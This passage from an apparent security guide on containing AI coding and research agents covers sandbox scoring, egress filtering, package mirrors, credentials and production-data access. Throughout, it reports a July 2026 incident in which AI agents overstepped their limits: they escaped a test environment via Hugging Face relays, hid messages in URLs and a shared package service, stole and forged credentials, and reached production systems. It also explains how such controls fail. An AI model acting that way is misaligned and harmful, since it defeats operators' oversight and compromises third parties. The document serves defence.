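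The formula treats failures as accidents, but a capable agent searches for ways to cause them. It has good reason to look for a flaw that defeats several layers at once, and in July, agents posted what they found for others to use. The real share of failures with a common cause may therefore be well above 10%. CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* describes seven independent control layers for the company's own experiments with agents, each designed on the assumption that others may fail. That assumption is right, but the number of layers is weak evidence of protection until someone has checked what they have in common.

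### Scoring how strongly a rule is enforced

"Sandboxed" can describe anything from a proxy setting to a machine with no network card. In March 2026, a developer published a scale that separates these cases. georgebuilds, in *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, divides a sandbox into seven layers, including isolation from the host, the network boundary and credentials, and gives each a strength from 0 to 4. A detailed rubric, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, supplies the examples for the network boundary:

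| Score | Meaning | Network example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No enforcement | Open network access |
| 1 | Cooperative: the agent's process can ignore it | A proxy setting |
| 2 | Software outside the process enforces it, and an operator can change it | A proxy to which the system redirects all traffic |
| 3 | The kernel enforces it, and nobody can weaken it during the session | A kernel packet filter |
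| 4 | Structural: the resource does not exist in the sandbox | No network card |

On the rubric's scale for isolation from the host, an ordinary container scores 2, gVisor scores 3, and microVMs and confidential virtual machines score 4. Scoring each layer separately shows gaps that a single label would hide. The hosted sandbox E2B, for example, scores 4 for its Firecracker microVM but 1 for credentials, because the agent can read them in its environment. georgebuilds uses the phrase "a false sense of security" for a strong virtual machine with an open network and exposed credentials.

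The scale is less useful for deciding where to put a rule. It rates a kernel filter above a proxy because an operator cannot loosen the filter during a session. But if the filter is in the agent's own kernel and the proxy is on another machine, an agent that takes over its kernel can remove the filter but is still restricted by the proxy. The rubric partly corrects for this by capping the score of any rule enforced inside a sandbox at the sandbox's isolation score. In a microVM that scores 4, however, the cap does not lower an internal filter's score of 3. A designer should therefore record where each rule runs as well as its score.

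georgebuilds scores a combination of products by taking the highest score at each layer. This gives no extra credit for having two mechanisms, so it avoids treating them as independent. But it assumes that the stronger mechanism still works in the combination and applies to all the traffic. For instance, Sandman's packet filter might not work properly under gVisor, and a proxy that checks only web requests leaves other connections to the weaker mechanism.

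A single network score can also hide important differences between routes. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of the software company Coder used public information to rate the network boundary in OpenAI's test environment as a 2. That score may fit the route through Artifactory, but it understates the block on direct connections. Rating each permitted route separately would have shown the difference.

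The taxonomy is a first version awaiting community review, and scores based on documentation are preliminary under its rubric. *AI Sandboxes* (2026), which covers a wider range of test environments, uses verbal ratings because numbers imply more precision than the evidence usually supports. It reserves "strong" containment for boundaries that someone has tested. Adding a similar testing requirement to the 0–4 scale would be sensible, since a vendor can document a kernel filter accurately and still ship a product that fails to install it.

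## Outbound traffic and shared services

A working filter still passes every connection its rules allow, and most agents need a few. A coding agent, for example, has to install packages, read documentation and call the language model. Each of these connections can carry data out as well as in, so its safety depends on what the system at the other end checks and what it does on request.

### A package installation and a web request

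Suppose a workspace can reach only a name server, a package mirror and an outbound proxy. The name server turns names into network addresses, and the proxy makes web requests for the workspace if the proxy's rules allow them. The agent installs a charting package from the mirror, then reads the package's documentation on a public website through the proxy.

| Stage | Check | Log | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
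| Install, at the name server | The name is on the company's internal list | Workspace, name, time | The mirror's private address |
| Install, at the mirror | The run's credential is valid, and staff have approved this version | Run, package, version | The package file |
| Web page, at the proxy before it connects | The site is on the list of permitted sites, and its address is public | Workspace, site, decision | An open connection or a refusal |
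| Web page, at the proxy once it has decrypted the request | The rules allow this type of request and this part of the site | Request type, full web address, size | The page or a refusal |

When the package file arrives, the installer computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and compares it with the hash recorded in the project. A match confirms that the file is the one the project expects, but the file could still be harmful. Any setup code in the package then runs with the agent's access, including access to the same name server, mirror and proxy.

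For the web page, the workspace sends the site's name to the proxy, which checks its rules and then looks up the address, so the workspace never looks it up itself. The last row of the table applies only if the proxy decrypts the traffic, which requires the workspace to trust a certificate that the company issues. Without decryption, the proxy can read the site's name and measure the amount of data, but it cannot read the page or anything the agent sends.

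Docker's sandboxes for coding agents follow this pattern. According to Docker's *Policies*, web traffic can leave a sandbox only through a proxy on the host. Users can allow other connections by address and port, but Docker always blocks UDP and ICMP. The proxy's log groups requests by site and lists the sandbox, the matching rule, the time of the latest request and the number of requests. This is enough to spot an unexpected destination, but finding out what an agent sent there requires the full web addresses and contents, which only a decrypting proxy can record.

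### Allowlists by address, name and request

An allowlist is a list of permitted destinations or requests, with everything else blocked. The kinds of rule differ in how much they can tell apart:

| Rule | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | One address, encrypted web port | Other sites at the same address |
| Site name | docs.example.org | Uploads to that site, or a connection that gives a false name |
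| Part of a site | The "guide" folder on docs.example.org | Data hidden in requests for pages in that folder |
| Request type | Downloads only | Data hidden in the web address |

Products also differ in which hosts a domain entry matches. In GitHub's firewall for its Copilot agents, a rule for a domain also allows every subdomain. In OpenAI's coding agent Codex, a plain domain entry matches only that exact host, according to *Agent approvals & security*. An administrator who copies an allowlist from Codex to Copilot therefore also allows every subdomain of the plain domains on it.

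Filtering outbound traffic by hostname is reliable only if the proxy receives the correct hostname. The proxy in Claude Code's local sandbox allows or blocks connections based on the hostname the program supplies, without decrypting the traffic. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* warns that code in the sandbox may therefore be able to reach unlisted hosts, and recommends a decrypting proxy for users who need a stronger guarantee.

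Rules on HTTP request types can let an agent retrieve content while blocking the requests normally used to send data. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes an option in Codex's cloud version that allows only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which normally retrieve content or information about it. OpenAI illustrates the danger with a bug report that asks the agent to run a script, which sends the project's latest commit message to an outside server. The option would block that request because it uses POST, the usual type for sending data.

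An agent limited to download requests can still send data out, because it can put the data in the web address it requests. OpenAI found that agents in training had passed notes to each other in web addresses that a shared index page stored. Blocking POST requests also breaks some ordinary work, because Git, the standard tool for managing code, uses them even to download code from a web server.

Approved sites that accept uploads are a larger gap. A cloud storage service may hold a company's test files and an attacker's files under the same parent domain, so a rule that allows the whole domain permits access to both. Cursor's *Security & Network* asks customers to allow the exact storage host where Cursor's agents upload screenshots and videos. It warns against a wildcard, which would let a hijacked agent reach every storage bucket in that Amazon region. Code-hosting sites raise the same problem,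 and Anthropic and Docker warn about allowing all of github.com.

On 26 May 2026, OpenAI's agents used an approved site, Hugging Face, as a route to other sites. Their research workload could reach the internet through WebCache, which was supposed to apply central controls. At 19:50 UTC, the agents requested a file from two Hugging Face datasets. Within 14 minutes, they had written to a Hugging Face repository using one of six publicly exposed user tokens they had found. By 20:54, they were sending a Google search through a relay program they had running on Hugging Face's application-hosting service.

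The sequence took 64 minutes. OpenAI has no evidence that it contributed to the July intrusion, but it shows why allowing requests based on the site's name was too coarse a rule. The task called for a download, but WebCache let through requests that wrote data and started a program. Blocking those writes at the proxy would probably have stopped the agents from building this relay.

Some sites can send requests to other sites for their users, even though they don't host the users' programs. In July, OpenAI's agents used a public website-screenshot service to contact other sites and return the results as images. Translation and link-preview services can create similar paths, so a reviewer should check what a site can fetch as well as what it can store.

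### Name lookups as outbound traffic

A domain name system (DNS) lookup can carry data out of a workspace that has no internet route, as with AWS's resolver. When a program looks up a name in an outside domain, an ordinary company name server forwards the query until it reaches a server that the domain's owner controls. The owner sees the whole name, including any data an agent put in front of the domain, and can send data back in the response.

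The safest name server for a workspace answers from a fixed list of internal names and forwards no queries. The proxy looks up outside names itself, after checking them against the allowlist. If it looked them up first, the query would reach the domain's owner even when the proxy then refused the name.

The workspace must also be unable to query outside DNS servers directly. Docker's block on UDP stops ordinary DNS lookups, but some public services accept lookups over HTTPS, so those services need to stay off the allowlist too.

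Because the proxy looks up domain names itself, an attacker who controls a permitted domain can point it to an address inside the company's network and use the proxy to reach an internal system. When a user has turned on the Codex proxy, it blocks names that resolve to private addresses and names whose lookup fails.

An attacker can still defeat this check by changing the address between the check and the connection, which is called DNS rebinding. OpenAI says its check reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. A proxy can prevent the attack by connecting to the exact address it checked. OpenAI also recommends outbound controls at a lower layer if hostile name servers are a concern. A firewall that blocks the proxy from connecting to internal systems would serve this purpose, because it works even if the proxy gets the lookup wrong.

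### How a shared service becomes an indirect path

One mirror or cache usually serves many workspaces, and in July a single package service gave OpenAI's agents both an exit and a message board. The danger comes from what the service does for its users:

| What the service does | Path it can open | Design answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fetches outside content on request | Workspace to the internet | Load the content in advance and give the service no outbound route |
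| Stores what its users write | One agent's run to another | Read-only access, with separate storage and credentials for each run |
| Serves both sandboxes and trusted machines | Workspace to production | A separate instance for each zone |

If a service fetches addresses on request, removing its outbound route works even after an agent takes over the service, provided that a firewall outside the service enforces the removal. Filtering the addresses that users may request is weaker, because the filter runs on the service and an agent that controls the service can ignore it.

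Read-only access is harder to achieve than it sounds, because a service can change its own stored data while handling a download. The July message board needed only permission to install packages. When a mirror for agents handles a request, it should therefore create nothing that another run can see. A cache that stores files as they are requested does not quite meet this standard, because one run can tell from a file's presence that an earlier run requested it.

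When agents can write to a shared service, an incident is also harder to clean up. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 repositories on the package service that agents had used for messages. A credential that works for only one run and expires when the run ends lets investigators trace each request to the agent that made it, but it does not by itself separate the runs.

Storage that carries over between runs needs the same care. Anthropic's cloud version of Claude Code saves a copy of the machine's files after the user's setup script finishes and before Claude starts, and later sessions begin from that copy. Packages that Claude installs during a session do not carry over, so one agent cannot use this cache to pass information to the next. But Anthropic reuses the copy for about seven days, so a hostile package that the setup script installed would be in every new session until the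 cache expires or someone changes the setup.

The third row of the table covers services such as a store of container images. In July, OpenAI's package service cached an attacker's image under a trusted name, because it interpreted the request one way when choosing where to fetch the image and another way when choosing where to store it. Separate instances for agent workspaces and production would keep such an image out of production. Machines can also request an image by its hash instead of its name, as in Podala Narasimha's sample sandbox. A substituted image has a different hash, so the machine would reject it.

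### A package mirror on two machines

A company can apply these answers to a package mirror by splitting it in two. An importer talks to the public internet and a read-only server talks to the agents, so that no machine an agent can reach has an outbound route. A package then moves through the design as follows:

1. Staff add the package, its version and the packages it depends on to an approved list.
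2. The importer downloads those files from the public registry, compares their hashes with the published ones and scans them.
3. The importer opens a connection to the read-only server and adds the files. Its credential lets it add new files, but not replace old ones or read anything on the server, including the logs.
4. Workspaces download the files from the server. The server opens no connections of its own, and a firewall blocks any that it attempts.

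The workspaces cannot connect to the importer. Administrators collect the server's logs over a connection that they open, as in the reference layout.

| Machine compromised | What the attacker gains | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only server, by an agent | Can alter packages for other workspaces, watch their requests and pass messages between runs | The internet, production |
| Importer, by a hostile package | Internet access, and control over new packages for the workspaces | Results from the workspaces, production |
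| Both | A two-way route between the workspaces and the internet | Production |

An agent that takes over the server can do serious damage to other agents. The hash check limits this damage for packages whose hashes a project has already recorded, but a workspace installing a new package would need the correct hash from a source other than the compromised server. The agent can reach the importer only by replying when the importer connects, and it would need a flaw in the importer's software to exploit that connection.

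The importer downloads and unpacks strangers' code, so it is likely to handle hostile files. An attacker who controls it can plant a package and get commands run in a workspace, but has no obvious way to collect the results. The importer must not be able to read the server's logs, because the planted code could put data in the names of packages it requests, and the attacker could then read those names in the logs.

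An attacker needs one flaw to reach the internet through an ordinary mirror, but two with the split design. If both machines run the same repository software, one flaw may work on both. Many installers can download from a plain directory of files, so the server can be a simple file server, which has far fewer features to attack.

Production stays out of reach in every row only if its mirror has its own importer. If one importer fed both mirrors, an attacker who controlled it could plant the same package in the workspaces and in production.

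The main difficulty with this design is that agents will need packages the server doesn't have. If agents could add names to the importer's list, the importer would request whatever name an agent chose from the public registry, and the name could carry data out. A person should approve additions, or the importer can load thousands of popular packages in advance. Staff also need to import security updates promptly, because the server will keep supplying the old version until they do.

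### Full denial, cached access and inspected live access

Blocking all outbound traffic suits tasks whose needs are known in advance, such as fixing a bug in a project with a working test suite. Codex's cloud version first runs a setup script with full internet access to install the packages the agent needs, then starts the agent offline.

The weakness is in the setup phase. According to OpenAI, user-configured secrets are available during setup, and OpenAI removes them before the agent starts. A hostile package installed by the setup script could therefore read those secrets and send them out while it still has internet access. Installing packages from an internal mirror, with no other outbound access during setup, would prevent the package from sending the secrets over the internet.

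Cached web access suits reading tasks, such as checking how a library has changed. Codex searches an index of web pages that OpenAI maintains, and by default it returns stored results instead of fetching live pages. The agent sends no request to the site, so an attacker cannot use an ordinary page visit to collect data. The stored text can still contain hostile instructions, and OpenAI tells users to treat the results as untrusted.

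Some work needs a live connection, such as testing a program against a partner's service or reading a security notice published that morning. For these cases, Podala Narasimha recommends sending the traffic through an inspecting proxy and requiring approval.

OpenAI's new rules for its research network similarly restrict high-risk workloads to a cached service, while other workloads can fetch live pages case by case. OpenAI also monitors approved connections for intrusions, signs of stolen data and unusual volumes of traffic. This can catch a large upload, but a few hundred bytes in a web address are hard to distinguish from normal use.

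A proxy that inspects encrypted traffic holds the decrypted contents of every request, including passwords, which makes it an attractive target. Some tools also fail behind a proxy. Anthropic says that a few package managers, including Bun, do not work correctly with the one in its cloud sessions.

How much access is acceptable should depend on what else is in the workspace. Podala Narasimha draws on an idea that Willison popularised and Meta formalised as the "Agents Rule of Two". Serious harm usually requires a session to combine three things: untrusted input, access to sensitive data or powerful actions, and a way to communicate outside or change something. An agent with live web access is much less dangerous if its workspace contains no private code or credentials.

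A company can have one agent do web research in an empty workspace and pass a summary to an offline coding agent. The summary could still contain an attacker's instructions, but the coding agent would have no direct way to send the code out. For everyday programming, an internal package mirror and cached search cover most needs at moderate cost. Tests of an agent's attack skills still call for blocking all outbound traffic.

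### Defaults in coding-agent products

Several major products now restrict internet access by default, but the restrictions vary widely:

| Product | Default access for the agent's commands | Exception or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, cloud (OpenAI) | None after setup | Setup scripts have full internet access |
| Codex, local (OpenAI) | None | Turning the network on without the separate proxy gives unrestricted access |
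| Claude Code, cloud (Anthropic) | Package registries and other listed sites | GitHub and outside tools called connectors use separate routes |
| Claude Code, local sandbox (Anthropic) | No site until the user approves it | The user has to turn the sandbox on |
| Copilot cloud agent (GitHub) | GitHub's own hosts and a recommended list | The firewall does not cover setup steps or servers for external tools |
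| Cursor cloud agents (Cursor) | Unrestricted | Even the strictest mode allows Cursor's services and code hosts |
| Docker sandboxes (Docker) | The user chooses when first starting the software | One of the three choices allows everything |

Vendors can change these settings at any time, so administrators should check the current documentation.

A default that permits only listed sites can still be broad. Claude Code's cloud list includes storage services from Google and Cloudflare, as well as every name under amazonaws.com, which covers far more than the regional storage wildcard that Cursor warns about. Anthropic sends the traffic through a security proxy that screens for malicious requests, but a company worried about code theft should replace the default list with its own.

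Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, has an optional list of common dependencies that contains the 71 domains in the equivalent Codex list plus two Amazon domains. Both lists include github.com. Amazon describes Kiro's narrowest access level, which allows little beyond code repositories, as the most secure and recommends it for tasks that need no outside packages. GitHub is stricter in a separate product, Agentic Workflows. The default list for that product, given in GitHub's *Network Permissions*, covers only basic infrastructure.

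When the Copilot firewall blocks a request, it adds a warning to the agent's proposed code change with the address and the command that tried to reach it. This helps administrators who want a shorter allowlist, because reviewers can see whether the agent needed a package or tried to contact something unrelated to the task. GitHub cautions that sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall.

Administrators also need to check who can loosen the defaults and what happens if a sandbox fails to start. In Cursor, a user's own setting overrides the team's unless an administrator on the enterprise plan locks it. By default, Copilot lets each repository's administrators decide whether to use the firewall, but the organisation's owners can enforce it. If Claude Code's local sandbox cannot start, the program shows a warning and runs commands without it, unless the company has configured the program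 to stop instead.

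## Credentials and access to production databases

A correctly configured firewall can still let an attacker into a production database, because it has to allow some machine to connect. The firewall checks where a connection comes from and where it goes, and the database checks the credential. A compromised agent that controls a permitted machine and has a valid credential passes both checks.

OpenAI reports that Hugging Face's dataset workers could query a database, and that the program the agents installed on those workers in July returned limited results from it. By the afternoon of 12 July, the agents also had credentials for Hugging Face's production databases.

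OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) distinguishes between having a valid credential and having authority for a task. In its example, an agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but nobody asked the agent to commit the company to a contract. A database password has the same weakness, since it works equally well for producing a monthly report and for copying the whole customer table.

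### Where credentials collect

Workspaces accumulate credentials because most tools need one, and the most convenient place to put it is often one that every program in the workspace can read. The July agents found credentials in most of the usual places, on both companies' machines:

| Place | Why credentials end up there | What happened in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | Programs inherit these settings when they start | A hostile dataset made a Hugging Face worker return its own |
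| Files | Build tools save logins between uses | Agents took build-system tokens from a disk at OpenAI |
| Metadata service | The cloud provider supplies the machine's temporary credentials there | The agents' program uploaded them from Hugging Face's workers |
| Cluster secret store | Pods get their passwords from it | Agents read keys for Hugging Face's source code and VPN |
| Logs and caches | Programs save more than they need to | Agents found key material that earlier agents had left in a cache |

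Tool configurations often contain credentials. Red Hat's *Zero Trust for autonomous agentic AI systems* (2026) describes agents and tools that pass a user's token to the next service or rely on a fixed key instead. A flaw in one tool can then expose a credential that works on other systems.

Credentials can also end up in the model's context, the text the model reads at each step. If an agent prints its environment variables while looking for a bug, any access tokens among them go to the model provider and remain in the transcript. OpenAI's guide advises companies to manage and use longer-lived credentials outside the context.

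HashiCorp's *With great AI power comes the need for zero trust responsibility* calls long-lived credentials in such places persistent targets. HashiCorp sells software that moves secrets into one protected store. A store makes credentials easier to replace but also concentrates them, and at OpenAI the agents read 956 secrets from a single service. Each workload should therefore be allowed to read only the secrets it uses. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) suggests first moving the most widely shared credential into a managed store and replacing it.

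### How workload identity works

Workload identity is an identity that the platform issues to a running program, so the program needs no stored password. In a Kubernetes cluster connected to a cloud provider, it works roughly as follows:

1. The cluster establishes what is running. It started the pod, so it has a record of the pod's machine and its service account, the named identity under which the pod makes requests.
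2. The cluster gives the pod a signed token that contains this identity, an expiry time and an audience, which is the service that may accept the token.
3. The program sends the token to the cloud's identity service, which checks the signature and returns a short-lived credential with a limited scope, meaning the actions it allows.
4. The program presents that credential to the database or other resource, which checks the signature, audience, expiry and scope before carrying out the request.
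5. The cluster renews the token while the pod runs. Once the pod stops, nothing renews it, and the last credential soon expires.

Suppose a reporting program has a credential that lets it read order totals from one database for 15 minutes. Any other database should refuse the credential because its audience is limited to the first database. The first database should refuse a request to delete an order because the credential's scope covers only reading order totals, and it should refuse any request after 15 minutes because the credential has expired.

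Podala Narasimha recommends a separate service account for each agent and each class of tool server, and no cluster token in the sandboxes that run the agent's code. Step 1 shows which program the cluster started, but not who controls it now. A hijacked agent keeps its identity, and a hostile package in the same container can usually read the agent's token.

OpenAI's guide adds a token for the task, tied to the agent's runtime and to the person who requested it. The agent's software exchanges this token for narrower credentials as the work proceeds. The company can then refuse a request outside the task before any credential for it exists.

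Expiry is most useful against copied credentials. In July, the agents posted Hugging Face's production credentials to their message board 26 minutes after a worker first disclosed its settings, and used the VPN key almost 27 hours after finding it. A one-hour limit might not have stopped agents who read the message board promptly, but the VPN key would have expired before they used it. On 9 July, by contrast, Artifactory issued one-year tokens to agents that had not logged in.

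Short-lived tokens offer much less protection while the agent still controls the machine. The program on Hugging Face's workers checked for new commands every five seconds, so the agents could have collected a new token whenever the old one expired.

The scheme also depends on the key that signs the tokens. On 12 July, an agent used signing material stolen from Hugging Face to forge a token, then downloaded a 731-megabyte private file. An attacker with the signing key can keep making new tokens, so expiry no longer limits their access. The issuer should therefore run on a system that no workspace can reach, and its key should be kept in hardware that signs tokens without releasing the key.

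### Binding a token to a machine or network

Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. This let the July agents divide the work. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent took a production credential from the message board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset, without having to break into the worker it came from.

A bound token works only if the sender also proves something that a copy of the token cannot supply. Usually, the token contains the fingerprint of a public key. The program signs each request with the matching private key, and the receiving service refuses requests without a valid signature. Beyond Identity's *The attacker gave Claude their API key* describes a product in which the signature covers the type of request, the web address, the time and a single-use value, so an attacker who intercepts a signed request cannot use its signature for a different one.

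The private key needs better protection than the token. If both are in ordinary files, an agent can copy them together. A security chip, or a separate machine like Airlock's, can sign requests without letting the agent read the key.

A service can also bind a token to a network by accepting it only from certain addresses or over a private link. This usually requires no change to the program that sends the request. The restriction is weaker if many workspaces share an outbound gateway, because their requests all come from the same address. It also fails once an attacker gets onto the approved network, as the agents did with Hugging Face's VPN key.

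*Zero Trust for AI Agents*, Anthropic's guide to securing agents, proposes asking whether a control makes an attack impossible or just tedious. *Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Sets the Right Test*, a response to the guide, argues that short-lived tokens fail this test because a copy works until it expires. This is true of bearer tokens, but binding a token to a machine's security chip largely solves the problem. A hijacked agent on that machine can still use the token by having the chip sign its requests, and then only the token's scope limits what the agent can do.

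### Two credentials from the same workers

Scope made the difference between two credentials that agents obtained from Hugging Face's workers on separate occasions.

OpenAI reports that a GPT-5.6 Sol agent obtained the temporary credential of the node, the machine a worker runs on. Another agent, running the research model, used a worker's service account identity to read the cluster-access tool's connector credential. Within hours, other agents had created pods in two connected clusters, but OpenAI does not say that they used the connector credential.

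| | Node credential | Connector credential |
|---|---|---|
| How the agent got it | From the machine's metadata service | By reading a cluster secret as the worker |
| What it allowed | Reading one node and its pod | Listing about 54 destinations and one cluster's full inventory |
| What limited it | The cluster refused wider listings and secrets | The access to the cluster was read-only |

Both agents started with control of a worker, so that control was not enough by itself to reach other clusters. The node credential's limits did not protect the secrets, because the service account had wider permissions. A designer has to check every identity a compromised machine can use, since the agent can choose the one with the widest permissions.

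Podala Narasimha's rules would have blocked this route because they withhold permission to read secrets or to create tokens for other service accounts. Either permission can lead directly to wider access. The July agents also used Kubernetes' token-request function as a step toward root access on a node. The rules are meant for agents, but they should also apply to a worker that opens files from strangers.

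### Four ways to supply production data

Some tasks need production data, such as investigating a customer's complaint or finding out why sales fell. Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, warns in *Zero risk isn't the job* (2026) that refusing every request for it leads employees to connect agents on their own, where the security team cannot monitor them.

A company can supply the data in four main ways, which leave a compromised agent with very different powers:

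| Method | What the agent can read | What it can change | What it can overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked copy | Everything in the copy, plus any identities it can work out | The copy | The copy's server |
| One-way export | The exported fields, as they were at the time of export | Its own copy of the export | The export store |
| Read-only replica | Every current record its login permits | Nothing, if the restriction holds | The replica, and sometimes the main database |
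| Access broker | The results of approved queries | Nothing, unless an approved query makes changes | The database, within the broker's limits |

**Masked copies** keep the structure of the real data but replace names, card numbers and other sensitive fields. They suit software tests that depend on realistic records. The masking has to happen inside production, because otherwise the agent could read the originals.

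Masking is hard to do well. A birth date, postcode and sex can be enough to identify someone whose name has been removed, and free-text notes often contain names. Replacing a phone number with its plain hash gives weak protection, because a ten-digit number has only 10 billion possible values and an agent can hash them all and look for matches.

**One-way exports** contain only the fields that a task needs, such as each day's orders by region. A job inside production writes them to a store that the agents can read. The reference layout would need one new rule allowing production to open a connection to the export store. The job's credential should let it add files but not read anything, because data that an agent had altered could otherwise carry an attack into production.

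The agents have no connection to the database, and they cannot slow it down because the timing of the export job is controlled from the production side. However, an agent cannot answer a question that needs data outside the export until someone changes the export.

**Read-only replicas** are additional database servers that continuously receive changes from the main one. They are popular for analysis because they are current and accept any query. A compromised agent can't edit data on a replica, but it can copy every table its login can read, including any passwords or tokens the application stores there.

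Access to a replica can also put the main database at risk. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, a standard replica includes the main server's user accounts, so a login for the replica may also work on the main server if the agent has a route there. One PostgreSQL setting stops the replica from cancelling long queries, but it makes the main server keep old versions of changed rows. A query that runs for hours can therefore slow the main server and fill its disk. Query time limits reduce this risk, and a replica that receives only selected tables exposes less data.

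An **access broker** holds the database credential instead of the agent. The agent sends the broker the name of an approved query and a value such as an order number, and the broker runs the query and returns the result. *Enforcing Anthropic’s Zero Trust for AI Agents Framework*, from the identity security industry group IDSA, describes brokers that generate a temporary credential for each session and insert it into the connection, so the agent never holds it.

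Hiding the credential from the agent is of limited use if the agent can still send any query, because it can then read everything the broker can. A list of approved queries is safer than a list of forbidden ones. Anthropic has found that more capable models are better at finding workarounds that nobody thought to forbid.

Approved queries can still reveal more than their author intended. Suppose a broker reports only the average spending of groups of customers. If ten customers average $500, they spent $5,000. If the group averages $400 without one of them, the other nine spent $3,600, so the missing customer spent $1,400. Fixed groups prevent this calculation better than a minimum group size. The broker also needs to limit the number of requests, the rows it returns and how long each query runs.

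If the broker has a flaw that lets an agent run commands on it, the agent gains the broker's credential, or at least the use of it. The database should therefore restrict the broker's account to the tables and actions its queries need.

A one-way export is the best default for most agents because it needs no path from the agents' side to the database. A broker is worth the added risk when agents must work on individual current records, as in customer support. A full replica is the hardest to justify because it exposes the most data for the sake of questions nobody has defined yet.

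### The confused deputy

An attacker can misuse a broker without stealing its credential or running code on it, by tricking it into using permissions the attacker lacks. A program tricked this way is called a confused deputy. In the classic example, a compiler had permission to update a system's billing file. A user without that permission named the file as the destination for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

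At OpenAI, Artifactory fetched outside pages for agents that were not allowed to fetch them directly. Hugging Face's worker similarly used its own permission to read local files for an outsider when it processed the first hostile dataset.

A database broker can easily give an agent records it should not see. Suppose a support agent is working on a complaint from customer 17, and a hostile message causes it to request customer 42's orders. The broker can read every customer's orders, so it will return them if it checks only that the agent may use the "customer orders" query.

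Podala Narasimha proposes token exchange, in which the gateway in front of the tools swaps the user's token for a narrower one that identifies both the user and the agent. The tool server then allows only what both of them may do. If an employee may read orders and payments for European customers, and the agent may read orders for any customer, the new token allows the agent to read only European customers' orders. Red Hat also argues for token exchange, because trust established at one service does not otherwise carry over securely to the next.

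Token exchange prevents employees from using the agent to exceed their own permissions. It does not fully solve the example, because customers 17 and 42 may both be European, so the broker also has to check the task. It can take the customer number from the support ticket instead of from the agent, as long as the agent cannot edit that part of the ticket. The agent would need a new approval for a request outside the ticket.

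A person should also approve access before the agent reads the data. In an example from OpenAI's guide, an agent reads customer records and drafts a message, which a person approves before it is sent. By then the agent has already read the records and may be able to disclose them by another permitted route.

### Identity or network separation as the primary control

Security companies disagree about whether identity controls or network segmentation should come first. Anthropic puts identity first, recommending that every workload have its own cryptographic identity and that each service accept connections only from callers named in its policy. It writes that network segmentation "can still reduce blast radius and noise, but it is a backstop."

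Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* explains this order. A company cannot enforce limits on an agent or trace an action back to it unless the agent has a verifiable identity. A network address is a poor substitute because workloads often change addresses and many can share one.

Abrams (2026), writing for Akamai, argues that companies should use microsegmentation to eliminate unauthorised network paths. Akamai notes that valid credentials can get a compromised agent past a traditional firewall. It recommends rules that check the identity of the process opening each connection, so a hostile program could not use a path meant for another program on the same machine. Akamai sells a microsegmentation product and Pomerium sells identity-based access controls, so both have a commercial interest in their side of the argument.

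Akamai and Anthropic disagree less than it seems. Akamai takes Anthropic's "backstop" to mean coarse segmentation, which divides a network into a few large zones. Anthropic did not limit the term that way, but in the same article it prefers "network paths that do not exist" to paths that are merely inconvenient, and it wants access to always require more than stolen credentials. In *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026), the announcement of its guide, Anthropic concedes that traditional access controls will not stop agents from misusing legitimate permissions.

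Testing each control alone against a stolen token and a vulnerable service shows where they differ:

| Attack | Identity checks alone | Network separation alone |
|---|---|---|
| Agent uses a stolen token from another machine | Fail against a bearer token until it expires, but can stop a bound token | Blocks the attack if that machine has no route to the database |
| Agent uses a token on the machine it belongs to | Limit the agent to the token's scope | Does not stop the agent if the machine has a permitted route |
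| Agent exploits a flaw in the database's login software | Fail, because the flaw bypasses them | Blocks the attack from any machine without a route |
| Agent takes over a service that may query the database | Limit the agent to that service's permissions | Does not stop the agent, because the service has a route |

The events of July include evidence for both sides. The node credential supports Anthropic's position, because the agent was already inside the cluster and the limits on an identity kept it from reading secrets.

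On 26 June, agents sent Artifactory a forged administrator token with an invalid signature, along with a genuine refresh token. Artifactory returned an administrator token with a valid signature, which would have passed any later signature check. A service that trusts an identity issuer is also exposed to the issuer's flaws, but an agent without a network route to the service cannot use the token there directly.

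The download of Hugging Face's source code is weaker evidence for network separation. Agents found a key for the code repositories on the evening of 11 July and downloaded the code about 29 hours later, after joining the VPN. OpenAI says the agents used the VPN to get around network protections on the repositories. The network boundary probably contributed to the delay, but the agents may also have been busy with other systems.

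The best primary control depends on whether the two systems need to communicate. An agent workspace almost never needs a direct connection to a production database, so the primary control should be the absence of a network route, with identity checks as a backup in case someone later adds one. A broker does need that connection, so its safety depends mainly on the scope of its credential and its checks on each request. Anthropic's order therefore suits services that have to work together better than it suits agent workspaces.

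Process-level segmentation uses identities to decide which network connections to allow, so an attacker who can forge those identities may defeat both the segmentation and the database's credential check. A firewall rule that blocks every connection from the workspaces to the database does not depend on the identity issuer, as long as the attacker cannot use the same stolen credential to edit the firewall.

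## Corporate VPNs

A firewall rule between the workspaces and the database blocks an agent only when its traffic comes from the workspaces. A corporate VPN can give the same agent a second address inside the company's network, one that other firewall rules accept.

### How a VPN admits a device

In a traditional VPN, all traffic passes through a gateway, a server at the edge of the company's network. When an employee connects from home, the process is roughly this:

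1. The laptop opens an encrypted connection, called a tunnel, to the gateway and checks the gateway's certificate.
2. The employee logs in, usually with a password and a second factor such as a prompt on a phone. The gateway may also check for a certificate that the company put on the laptop.
3. The gateway assigns the laptop an internal address, such as 10.20.0.15, and sends it a list of routes, which are the address ranges to reach through the tunnel.
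4. The laptop's operating system creates a virtual network card and sends all traffic for those ranges through it. The gateway decrypts the traffic and passes it to the internal network.

If the list contains every address that starts with 10, traffic to a database at 10.4.0.8 goes through the tunnel, while traffic to a public website goes out through the home router. Other companies send everything through the tunnel so they can inspect web traffic too.

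A route only determines where traffic goes. A firewall behind the VPN gateway can still block connections to a database, but many companies apply the same rules to every address the gateway assigns. A salesperson's laptop can then connect to the database server, and only the database's own login protects the records.

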